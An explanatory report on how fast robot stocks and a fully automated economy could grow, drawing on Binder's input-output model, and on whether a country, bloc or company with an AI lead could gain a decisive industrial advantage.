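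Batteries, cameras, bearings, wiring and simple motion sensors are plentiful. Even a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1 percent of the world's cameras. At Todd's scale, however, plentiful parts become scarce too. A billion robots with a 2-kilowatt-hour battery each would need 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries, equal to today's entire yearly output. They would also need 2,000 times the present output of planetary and cycloidal reducers. Carmakers already cut enormous numbers of gears for automatic transmissions, and they might supply some of the increase if robot designers could accept gears with looser tolerances.

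Rare-earth magnets, which most robot motors contain, are a supply risk because China makes about nine tenths of them. If a humanoid needs 2 to 4 kilograms, building ten million a year would take 20,000 to 40,000 tonnes. World output is in the low hundreds of thousands of tonnes, so the new demand would be large but not impossible to meet. In April 2025, China began to require licenses for exports of several rare earths and magnets that contain them, and Musk said the rule had affected Optimus. A country outside China could therefore face a shortage long before the world as a whole did.

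These ceilings are all rough. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, called it "nearly impossible" to estimate demand for robots and their parts, because no standard parts list exists and private companies rarely publish supply data. Denain and Rivière expect their counts of screws, sensors and motors to be too low for the same reason, which would make the true ceilings higher.

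### From yearly output to the number of working robots

Fast growth in output takes time to greatly increase the number of machines at work. IFR's forecasts imply about 6 million industrial robots at the end of 2027, including about 700,000 installed that year. The table applies Denain and Rivière's range of speedups to IFR's expected growth of 7 percent a year, so output multiplies by 1.5 to 2.35 each year. The table also assumes about 1.1 million old robots go out of service between 2028 and 2030. In the two middle rows, output follows IFR's forecast through 2028 while companies build new factories.

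| After a shock at the end of 2027 | Installed in 2030 | In use at the end of 2030 | Average growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 0.9 million | 7.3 million | 7% a year |
| Output grows 1.5 times a year from 2029 | 1.7 million | 8.4 million | 12% a year |
| Output grows 2.35 times a year from 2029 | 4.2 million | 11.5 million | 25% a year |
| Output grows 2.35 times a year from 2028 | 9.1 million | 19.5 million | 48% a year |

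The last row ignores the time needed to build factories, so it is more an upper limit than a forecast. In the row above it, output grows nearly sixfold in three years, while the number of working robots does not quite double. Most of that increase comes late, with the stock growing about 48 percent in 2030 alone, so the three-year average understates how fast the stock would be growing by the end.

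Humanoids would add to this. If makers build 200,000 in 2028 while new factories go up, and then increase output steadily to Denain and Rivière's figures of 1.5 million or 10 million a year by the end of 2030, about 1.7 million or 5.4 million humanoids would exist by then. Adding them to the 8.4 million and 11.5 million industrial robots gives a total of 10 to 17 million, compared with about 6.2 million at the end of 2027.

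The higher total, ten million humanoids and 4.2 million arms a year, would need about 53 million cycloidal reducers. That is 26 times current output, which is close to the most that Denain and Rivière consider plausible. The lower total would need five to six times current output.

How long robots last matters more after 2030. Todd assumes a humanoid working around the clock would wear out in three years, while IFR assumes an industrial arm lasts 12. With a three-year lifespan, makers producing 10 million humanoids a year could keep at most 30 million in use.

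A determined effort without full automation could therefore raise growth in the number of working robots from 9 percent a year to an average of 18 to 40 percent a year over its first three years. At those rates the number would double every two to four years, instead of every eight. Over the same three years, new compute growing 2.5 times a year would increase almost sixteenfold, while the number of robots would increase 1.6 to 2.7 times.

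## How fast an automated economy could copy its own machines

If robots mined the ore, built the factories and assembled the next robots without human workers, growth would depend on how much machinery it takes to make machinery. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates this from American government statistics in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, close to Davidson and Hadshar's payback estimates, but would need several years to reach that pace.

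### What input-output tables contain

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other industry. The column for aluminum smelting, for example, shows how many cents' worth of electricity, ore and machining smelters buy for each dollar of aluminum they sell. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. He came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's AI Frontiers essay. The Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses the results to build the tables, the latest of which cover 2017.

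Binder combines tables for 398 industries with statistics on the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. He leaves out software and patents but adds about $7 trillion of highways, water systems and public power plants, because private industry depends on them. This brings the total to about $34 trillion.

### Calculating the growth rate

Industries use up some of an economy's output as materials and use some to replace worn-out equipment. The rest can go to new equipment, consumption or exports. Binder first sets consumption and exports to zero to find the fastest possible growth, so

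output = intermediate inputs + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital

An imaginary economy has a single industry that needs 1.2 units of capital to make one unit of output a year. Of that unit, 0.25 goes to materials and 0.05 to replacing worn-out capital, which leaves 0.7 units of net output. Adding all of it to the capital stock gives continuous growth of 0.7 / 1.2 = 0.58 a year, so the economy doubles in ln 2 / 0.58 = 1.2 years. After one year, output is about 1.8 times its starting level.

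With hundreds of industries, each of these numbers becomes a matrix (a grid of numbers), with a row for each good and a column for each industry that uses it:

- *A* holds the intermediate inputs, meaning the dollars of each good that an industry uses up per dollar of its own output.
- *D* holds the replacement needs, meaning the dollars of each good that an industry must buy every year to replace worn-out capital, per dollar of output.
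- *B* holds the capital requirements, meaning the dollars' worth of each good that an industry must own as equipment or buildings per dollar of yearly output.
- *I* is the identity matrix, which does the job of the number 1.

If *x* is the list of all industries' outputs and *r* is the growth rate they share, the balance becomes

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *rBx*

Moving the first two terms to the left and multiplying both sides by the inverse of (*I* − *A* − *D*) gives

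(*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹*B* *x* = (1/*r*) *x*

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of outputs that the matrix scales without changing its proportions, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The maximum growth rate is therefore 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of (*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹*B*. The largest eigenvalue is the right one because every industry's output is positive in its eigenvector. It is the number of years of production the economy needs to reproduce its own capital. In the one-industry case, it is 1.2 / 0.7, or 1.7 years.

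How fast an automated economy can grow depends on its mix of industries, as an example with two industries shows. Suppose that making $1 of steel a year uses up $0.20 of steel and requires $2 of machines, of which $0.10 wears out each year. Making $1 of machines a year uses up $0.40 of steel and requires $1 of machines, of which $0.05 wears out each year. The economy needs to make $0.50 of steel for every $1 of machines. Out of each $1 of machines made, $0.10 replaces worn-out ones in the two industries, and the other $0.90 expands a stock worth $2. The economy therefore grows 45% a year, but only when the value of its steel output is exactly half that of its machine output. An economy with a different mix has to change it before it can grow this fast.

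### Results with 2017 production methods

The growth rate depends on how hard factories run their equipment, so Binder uses four levels. Current use is taken from surveys. Full capacity means no machines sit idle during the hours factories already staff. Emergency use means running day and night, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance. At the theoretical maximum, every plant runs 168 hours a week.

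| Yearly growth rate | Current use | Full capacity | Emergency use | Round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| After paying for robots and compute | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| After doubling the cost of mining and fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| After construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| After consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

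Each row includes the costs in the rows above it. The rates come from Binder's May 2026 revision, which lowered them moderately by using more realistic costs for robots and compute. Binder thinks an automated economy would operate somewhere between emergency use and the theoretical maximum. It would double in 9 to 14 months if all output were reinvested. At the faster end, the number of machines would grow about as fast as new AI compute does now.

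Binder repeated the free-labor calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. He discounts Ireland, where multinational companies inflate output by booking profits, and the United Kingdom, whose capital data look wrong. Growth in the other 16 countries ranges from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France and averages 0.54. The United States is also at 0.54 on these tables, so its production methods are not unusually favorable. China, the largest buyer of industrial robots, is missing. Binder wrote on the forum LessWrong that he could find no reliable Chinese data but expected somewhat faster growth there, because Chinese industry relies more on labor.

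### What replacing workers costs

Binder assumes that humanoid robots replace physical workers, although he expects specialized machines to do much of the work more cheaply. In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and, working around the clock, does the work of about four people who each earn $70,000 a year. The AI that controls it runs in a data center. Binder uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10^15 calculations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power equipment, and can replace about 130 workers. At these costs, robot makers would account for 1.4 percent of output in the fastest-growing economy and data centers for 0.5 percent.

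Binder then made both costs ten times higher. At emergency use, growth before delays and depletion fell from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and the doubling time rose from about 11 months to 18. He writes that a tenfold cost increase has no significant effect on growth, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than 40 percent.

Carlsmith's plausible range covers a factor of ten thousand, so the true cost of compute could be more than ten times Binder's central figure. The number of years the economy needs to reproduce its capital (1 divided by the growth rate) rises almost linearly with the cost of replacing labor. It is 1.18 years with free labor, 1.27 at central costs and 2.17 at ten times those costs. Extending the line to a hundredfold increase in both costs gives about 11 years, or growth of 9 percent a year, the rate at which the robot stock grows today. Binder, posting on LessWrong as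 djbinder, conceded that AI systems needing a thousand times as much compute could greatly slow growth, but he expects this to be temporary because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

### Construction time, ore and oil

A factory under construction ties up steel and machinery without producing anything. If new capital takes *τ* years to start working, the machines that start today came from an economy that was smaller by a factor of e^(−*rτ*). For a growth rate of *a* without delays, the rate with delays is the solution of

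*r* = *a* × e^(−*rτ*)

Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Each makes up about half of the capital, so the overall average is 0.29 years. With *a* = 0.70, the formula gives *r* = 0.59, the same as his full model. A six-month average wait corresponds to about a year of construction, because builders spend the money gradually and there is almost no wait for the last materials. With no delay for equipment and a two-year wait for buildings, or about four years of construction, growth would still be 0.49 a year before depletion.

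Declining metal ores are a minor problem. Binder puts their total effect on growth at about 0.02 a year. Mined copper ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent today. Binder estimates that copper mines would need twice as much equipment per ton if the economy grew fivefold, and 3.3 times as much if it grew tenfold. After tenfold growth, the ore would approach 0.1 percent copper. Below that grade, the copper sits inside ordinary rock, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminum can replace copper in most wiring and motors, and iron is plentiful.

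Oil is scarcer, as the world has already extracted about half of its recoverable oil, and Binder estimates that building a second copy of today's capital stock would use up half or more of what remains. After that, an automated economy would need coal, gas or a different energy system. He calculates growth of 0.45 a year for a grid running on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, and 0.50 for a nuclear one, both at the costs projected for 2030 and before delays. In the summary table, doubling the cost of mining and fossil fuels is meant to cover this switch as well, but it lowers growth only to 0.70. Using 0.45 instead, with the same delays, gives about 0.40 a year and a doubling time of 21 months. Binder also writes that an economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one. He accepts a LessWrong commenter's objection that four hours of storage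 is too little for a reliable solar grid, so growth on solar power could be slower still.

### How much people consume

The last row of the table allows for consumption. It uses a standard model of saving, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, in which

growth = (maximum growth − *ρ*) / *η*

Here *ρ* measures how much people discount the future, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Estimates of *η* range from about 1 to 2. With *η* in that range and a small *ρ*, people reinvest between half and all of what they could. Binder's illustrative choice cuts growth to 0.32 a year at emergency use, which doubles the economy in 2.2 years, and to 0.57 a year with round-the-clock use, which doubles it in 1.2 years.

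These saving rates are the least certain part of the calculation. People might spend more if automated factories offered attractive new goods, or if they feared a catastrophe and saw little point in saving. Binder expects competition to raise saving instead. If two countries start out equal and could each grow 0.8 a year, but one reinvests only half its output, the other produces about twice as much after two years.

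### Why growth would start more slowly

The maximum rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The American economy makes mostly services and consumer goods:

| Industry | Share of US output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
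| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

A simple model shows how long the change might take. Investors put a share *s* of national output into a new automated sector every year, and the sector reinvests everything it makes. Its output matches the rest of the economy after

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln(1 + *rk*/*s*)

years, where *k* is the value of capital per unit of yearly output. With *r* = 0.6 and *k* = 3, investing 13 percent of output gives 4.5 years, and investing 0.1 percent gives 12.5. In Part 2 of the series, Binder gives about five and twelve years for these two shares. Thirteen percent is about what the United States now spends on physical capital. The growth rate matters much more than the initial investment, because the automated sector soon pays for its own expansion.

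Part 2 also has a more realistic model, in which a planner decides each year how much to invest in each of 71 industries while keeping people's consumption at today's level. Machinery and metals double within months. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest important sector, because they are already large and need about $7.60 of capital per dollar of yearly output. Binder uses utilities as a stand-in for the size of the whole economy, since every industry needs energy. In the model, energy production cannot double within the first two years, even if the economy reinvests everything it can.

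| Share of output saved | Average wait for new capital | Energy doubles after | Energy quadruples after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | none | 2.4 years | 3.8–3.9 years |
| 50% | none | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 50% | half a year | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 50% | one year | 5.8 years | 8.4 years |
| 30% | half a year | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |
| 30% | one year | 6.7 years | over 10 years |

All rows assume emergency use. In Binder's AI Frontiers essay, electricity doubles in about four years and again in another two, which is close to the third row. Saving more than about 70 percent hardly helps, because the limit is then how fast the machinery and construction industries can expand. Tearing down existing buildings and equipment for reuse gains a few months at most, since much of the existing capital is housing and most of the rest is used to make things people need.

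In this model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. At first, investors would compete for scarce machine tools and builders, so Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise and idle factories to reopen. Factories might hire more people during the boom.

Binder notes two simplifications that affect the speed of the modeled transition in opposite ways. The planner starts redirecting investment on the first day and uses mature automated construction crews, which makes the transition too fast. But the model starts from today's economy, and the economy would probably have shifted toward automation and machinery before AI could do all the work, so the transition could be faster than the model predicts.

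### Could chip factories hold growth back?

The main technical dispute over Binder's model concerns chips. One commenter on LessWrong argued that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year with current technology could be the main bottleneck, though perhaps only after several doublings of the economy. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, also on LessWrong, explains why this is hard. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that cost about $300 million and weigh 180 tons, and only one company, ASML, makes them. Chip makers also have to run real silicon wafers through thousands of steps, which interact in ways nobody fully understands, to learn how to avoid defects. More intelligence would help them interpret the results, but they would still have to wait for the wafers to be processed.

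Chips are already scarce. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes an executive at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, as saying that customers see TSMC's chips, not electricity, as their bottleneck.

Binder replies that chip production needs only a small fraction of an automated economy's capital, even if costs are high, and that the economy can make up for long lead times by building more factories early. If a chip factory took three years to build and tune, chip makers in an economy growing 0.59 a year would need 5.9 times as much capacity by the time it was ready, so they would have to keep nearly five new factories under construction for every one in use. That would be expensive but possible for an industry that makes up a small part of the economy. Binder admits that he hasn't investigated chips in detail and that one of his larger industries could contain a hidden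 bottleneck.

His central figures allow a rough check. One H100 does about 3.75 × 10^15 calculations a second, enough to control almost four robots by Carlsmith's central estimate. The 20 million robots in the fourth year of the transition would therefore need about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of all those sold by the end of 2025. If each robot needed ten times as much compute, the total would be 53 million, about as many as the world will have by the end of 2026 if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year. At a hundred times as much, it would be 530 million, which the world would not have until about the middle of 2029 at that pace. These comparisons assume that robots get all the chips. A chip shortage would therefore slow the first few years of the transition only if controlling a robot took far more compute than Binder assumes, or if other uses of AI took most of the chips.

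Later, chip output would have to double about every year along with everything else. Part 3 of the series models this by giving each industry its own delays, including commissioning time for chip factories and a 90-day production cycle for advanced chips. The growth rate is 0.68 a year, compared with 0.63 when all buildings have one delay and all equipment another. But Binder assumes that AI would make commissioning about three times as fast and shorten most production cycles by a similar factor. The argument about test wafers contradicts this assumption, so the disagreement is mostly about how much of the work of tuning a chip factory consists of waiting for physical results.

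Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to supply more than 10^36 calculations in total by 2034, because skilled people are in short supply. That shortage would affect the years before full automation, but Binder's model removes this limit by assumption.

### Factories designed for people

The 2017 tables describe factories run by people, so Binder's estimate is probably too low. Companies pay for offices, payroll departments, workers' lunches and drivers' cabs, and an automated economy would need none of these. Wages are also high today compared with interest rates, so firms buy durable machinery to save labor. In an automated economy, labor would be cheap and capital scarce, and a 1947 steel mill, with many workers and little machinery, could be a better design than a modern one. Binder calculates that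 the maximum growth rate with free labor has fallen by more than half since 1947.

| Production methods (emergency use, all output reinvested) | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods, with each industry's own delays | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and other costs of employing people | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labor-intensive methods | 1.28–1.41 | 6 months |
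| The best methods from five tables between 1947 and 2017, with the first three changes | 1.69–1.84 | 5 months |

Binder's central estimate in Part 3 is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. The rates leave out consumption and the rising cost of ore and oil. Removing offices is the change he trusts most. Anthropic's AI model Claude estimated how much cheaper each kind of equipment could become if it didn't have to last as long, and Binder says no measurements support the individual figures. He could compare only 97 of the 398 goods across decades, and comparisons of complex products such as machinery are less reliable than those of steel or electricity. Part 3 gives good reason to think that the 2017 methods are too slow for an economy without workers, but its fastest rates are much more speculative.

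Delays also reduce growth by a larger share when the economy would otherwise grow faster. In the formula above, doubling *a* from 0.70 to 1.40 raises growth with delays only from 0.59 to 1.04. Cheaper machines therefore help less and less if buildings still take as long to finish.

### Missing know-how

Input-output tables record what factories buy and sell, but not what their engineers know. According to productivity data Binder cites, a plant at the 90th percentile of a typical manufacturing industry gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. He attributes about a third of the spread between strong and weak plants to management, research, computing and education, and assumes AI could match the best plants on all four, which raises growth only modestly.

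Automated plants might also start out less productive than average, because their operators would lack the unwritten knowledge that Lee stresses in his debate with Cotra. If every plant in the one-industry example produced 20 percent less from the same materials and equipment, the economy would need 1.5 units of capital per unit of output and have 0.625 units left to invest. Growth would fall from 0.58 to 0.42 a year, and the doubling time would rise from 14 months to 20. If the shortfall lasted only a year or two while the systems learned, it would delay the build-out by months. A lasting shortfall in one essential industry would slow the build-out more, because every other industry would have to wait for its products.

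Binder assumes that the research needed to create AI and robotic workers is already done, and he uses production methods that real factories have already used. In his closed-economy model, American industry also makes the extra machine tools and chips that it would otherwise import, although foreign companies hold much of the relevant experience.

### Who would buy the output?

Another LessWrong commenter asked why anyone would double production every year when people want only so many cars. According to Binder's essay, giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, before counting new goods such as custom-built mansions. Tenfold growth takes 3.3 doublings, so at one doubling a year, ordinary consumer demand could absorb at least the first three years of growth.

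It is less clear whether consumers could pay. Another commenter pointed out that robots would push down wages while the building boom pushed up energy and raw material prices, so many households might not be able to afford the new goods. The buyers would then be the machines' owners, who might want more factories, data centers or weapons. Other commenters compared this to a computer game in which automated factories keep expanding whether or not the local inhabitants want their products. The demand objection is therefore more about what an automated economy would make, and for whom, than about whether it could grow.

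### All labor automated from the first day

The most important assumption in Binder's model is that machines can do all the work in construction, mining, manufacturing and utilities from the start, including awkward jobs such as repairing a power line. Jones and Tonetti's work shows how much this assumption contributes. They estimate that American businesses would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth after 1950 if they had stopped automating new tasks that year, even with all the improvements in machines since then.

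Binder writes that the standard forecast of slow growth is implicitly a forecast that full automation will not happen, and that this may be right but is "a claim about technology rather than economics". Someone who cross-posted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), to the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that Binder's work shows that fast growth is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. The four years until electricity doubles begin only when robots can do every essential industrial job. If full industrial automation has a one-in-five chance of happening by 2040, the chance that those four years have begun by then is at most one in five.

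## When a physically based AI advantage could arrive, and for whom

Suppose that a decisive advantage required 100 million working machines, twenty times today's stock of about 5 million industrial robots. Nobody knows the right number, and this one serves only to turn growth rates into dates. With *m* in place of 2, the doubling-time formula gives the number of years that *m*-fold growth takes at a yearly growth factor of *g*:

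*t* = ln *m* / ln *g*

The stock would take 35 years to grow twentyfold at 9 percent a year, 4.3 years if it doubled every year, and 1.3 years if it grew tenfold every year. Binder calculates roughly yearly doubling for a fully automated economy. Tenfold yearly growth is more than twice as fast as any past ramp-up that Denain and Rivière measured.

### How many machines, how good, and starting when

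| Machines needed | 9% a year | Doubling every year | Tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 8 years | 1 year | 4 months |
| 100 million | 35 years | 4.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 1 billion | 61 years | 7.6 years | 2.3 years |

If an estimate of the number of machines is off by a factor of ten, the date shifts by 27 years at today's growth rate, or by a little over three years if the stock doubles every year.

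Better machines have a similar effect. If each new machine did the work of four of today's robots, 23.75 million new ones plus the existing 5 million would match 100 million of today's. Growing the stock from 5 million to 28.75 million would take about 20 years at 9 percent a year, or about 2.5 years if it doubled every year.

The starting date matters more once growth is fast. IFR's forecasts imply almost 6.9 million industrial robots at the end of 2029. The table assumes the stock then grows 7 percent a year until the fast phase begins.

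| Start of the fast phase | Growth afterwards | 100 million machines by |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9% a year from 2025 | 2060 |
| January 2030 | Doubling every year | Late 2033 |
| January 2030 | Tenfold every year | Early 2031 |
| January 2035 | Doubling every year | Spring 2038 |
| January 2035 | Tenfold every year | Early 2036 |

Moving the start date by five years moves the arrival date by four and a half to five years, while replacing yearly doubling with tenfold yearly growth brings it forward by less than three. People who agree that automated industry would grow quickly can therefore still disagree by a decade or more about the arrival date, because they disagree about when robots will be able to do industrial work.

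### Between better thinking and more machines

Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that his median date for AGI was 2029, and he expects a shortage of machines to hold superintelligent systems back. If he is right about both, a leader in AI would have the best AI but an ordinary industrial base for some years.

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligent systems would soon solve robotics and make dramatic advances in other sciences within years, and that an industrial explosion would follow. He thinks superintelligence would probably bring a decisive military advantage. That advantage could come from new weapons or from a larger industry, but only the industrial advantage would have to wait for machines to multiply.

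A long wait for machines could also make the build-out faster once it began. If the leader's cognitive labor grows 7.5-fold a year and its build-out starts two years late, it starts with 56 times as much cognitive labor as it had two years earlier. If cognitive labor accounts for a third of costs, this increase makes the same machines about 1.5 times as productive at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and about twice as productive at 0.7. Under Binder's formula for construction delays, these gains shorten the doubling time from 14 months to 10 or 8 months, respectively.

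If growth started immediately, with a doubling time of 14 months, the stock would reach 100 million in 5.1 years. If it started two years late, the stock would get there in 5.4 years at the lower elasticity and 4.7 years at the higher one. This comparison overstates how well the late start does, because an early starter's cognitive labor would keep growing and speed up its later doublings. A wide gap between cognitive labor and machines therefore probably delays the advantage, but by much less than the length of the wait.

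Faster growth also gives rivals less time to react. A stock that grows at a constant rate reaches half its final size one doubling time before reaching full size. Suppose the leader is building toward 100 million machines. After it passed 50 million, rivals would have 14 months to react if the stock doubled every 14 months, eight months if it doubled every eight months, and eight years at today's growth rate of 9 percent a year.

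### What rivals could do in the meantime

The easiest way for rivals to respond to a leader is to copy it. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson treats copying as the strongest reason to doubt that a leader could pull away. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training techniques from American companies. When OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, a single graph of its performance against the computation it used made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Rivals can also train models on the output of any model whose owner sells access to it, and they can take apart any robot they can buy.

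A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks and spying to fall sharply once AI systems do the sensitive work, because no person would then know the secrets. The commenter also thinks hacking a more advanced AI developer would become much harder. This is a good point about algorithms, but it is weaker for robots and chips, which buyers can inspect. It also doesn't apply in the early months, when people still know the secrets.

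Sabotage would probably work better against the leader's AI than against its factories. Epoch AI's database of AI data centers covers 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Industrial robots are spread across factories worldwide, and losing any one factory matters little. A rival that feared being overtaken would therefore have most reason to strike early, while the lead still depended on a few large buildings. The LessWrong commenter thinks even a small nation with a sizeable head start could outgrow the world, but only if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo.

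Countries have to negotiate before the gap in machines opens, because a country that is about to win has little to gain from a deal. Binder doubts that restraint would last even if the United States and China both agreed to it. They would still have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI systems, and the temptation to defect would remain.

An agreement would be at least partly verifiable, because large construction sites are visible from space. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a data center in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023 to the start of its first building in June 2025, and uses cooling-tower fans and parked cars to judge which buildings were running. A new robot plant would give similar warning. Converting a car factory to make robots would be harder to detect, because the factory might look the same from above.

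A rival could also build up its own industry with the AI it has, since running robots would only require a system good enough for factory work. A rival that already had more factories, machine tools and suppliers might then stay ahead in machines despite being behind in AI.

### What a head start is worth

Binder's fourfold gain from a two-year head start assumes an economy that doubles every year. In general, the leader's gain is 2 to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time. At 9 percent growth a year, the same two years would give the leader only 19 percent more machines, while with six-month doublings they would give it sixteen times as many.

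The fourfold figure assumes the two countries start at the same size and growth is already at full speed. A country with a quarter of its rival's industry would need two years to catch up. The first two years are also the slowest. In Binder's transition model, energy output takes at least 2.4 years to double even without construction delays. A country two years into its build-out would therefore have many more robots than a rival that had not started, but less than twice the energy.

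If both economies then double every year, the ratio stays at four. The leader doesn't pull further ahead unless growth itself speeds up.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Davidson's argument depends on that acceleration. He considers a leader that never attacks anyone and simply becomes so much richer that it could dominate. In the Forethought essay's charts, output follows

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

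where *Y*₀ is starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose that a leader with 60 percent of world output starts out growing at 30 percent a year, while the rest of the world starts at 20 percent. The leader's share rises to 63 percent after one year, 69 percent after two and 86 percent after three. After 3.3 years it is 98 percent. Soon afterwards the equation gives infinite output, so real limits would have to take over before then.

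The leader must begin with more than half of world output, because otherwise everyone else could trade with one another and form the larger bloc. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and thinks a similar rise could take the United States to about 70 percent. This works if American output grows eightfold relative to everyone else's, which gives 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

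The leader must also accept a temporary loss of output, because no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to reinvent much of ASML's work on lithography machines before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson gives the example of a sudden end to trade that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, so it could get better terms by threatening to stop trading. He thinks gradual separation is more likely. If the economy were doubling every year, losing a few months would matter little compared with gaining dominance. This holds only if the leader can replace essential foreign goods quickly, which is unlikely for chip-making equipment.

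The hardest condition is preventing others from copying. American companies would compete to sell AI services abroad, and the government would have to block many profitable sales. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so the quickest way to earn money from advanced AI would be to direct, for example, German workers in German factories. The new robots would then be built in Germany, and each generation would build the next one there. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, even if American AI companies are far ahead. He leaves open whether American owners could buy up the foreign factories.

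Davidson thinks two kinds of group might make the effort to block copying. One is a small faction that has seized power in a leading country and uses obedient AI systems to control trade. The other is a bloc such as the United States and its allies, which already restrict exports of AI chips to China. Members of such a bloc might worry that a majority of them would later outgrow the rest in the same way, but Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a single government would mostly remove that worry.

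He is unsure whether copying would keep an American-led bloc below 90 percent of world output, and he calls the whole essay speculative. He also leaves out war, which is a large omission because countries that expected to become irrelevant within a few years would have strong reasons to attack, and some of them have nuclear weapons.

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by claiming resources in space. If each country claimed space resources in proportion to its output, the leader would keep its share but not increase it. Davidson thinks a first mover might be able to take almost everything, but he doesn't try to settle the question.

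### A single company

A company would have to outgrow its own government as well as foreign rivals. Davidson imagines one that gains a monopoly on the best AI and then tries to build more than half of the world's physical capital before a competitor catches up. The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion, so even spending $1 trillion a year would leave a buyer far behind. If the company started with $1 trillion of capital and had nine months, the capital would need to double every month:

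$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

Davidson estimated a doubling time of about a year right after AGI and bet against the company. At that rate, the company would need 8.6 years. He later added that the company might have systems far more advanced than the first AGI by that stage, which would make rapid doubling more plausible.

The monopoly is also a strong assumption. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A company trying to buy most of the chips would have to outbid or persuade several of the world's richest firms, and they would notice the attempt.

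### The United States leads in chips and China in robots

China installed 59 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, and the United States installed 6 percent. According to IFR, Chinese manufacturers supplied 55 percent of the robots installed in China, so the country could keep adding large numbers even if foreign suppliers stopped selling to it.

In AI the order is reversed. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI tracked by satellite, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, uses 170 megawatts of power and cost an estimated $6.4 billion. Epoch AI projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the capacity of the largest American site kept doubling every seven months until then, Horinger would have about 2 percent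 as much.

Comparing two buildings can mislead, because a country might spread its chips over many sites. National totals show a similar but smaller gap. Using customs records, Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for May 2025, put the United States at about three quarters of the performance of the world's chip clusters and China at 15 percent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at about 11 percent of AI compute measured by electrical power and assumes that share will reach about 15 percent by 2031.

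China can also use chips outside its borders. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every source and arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese users reach remotely | 1,026,000 |

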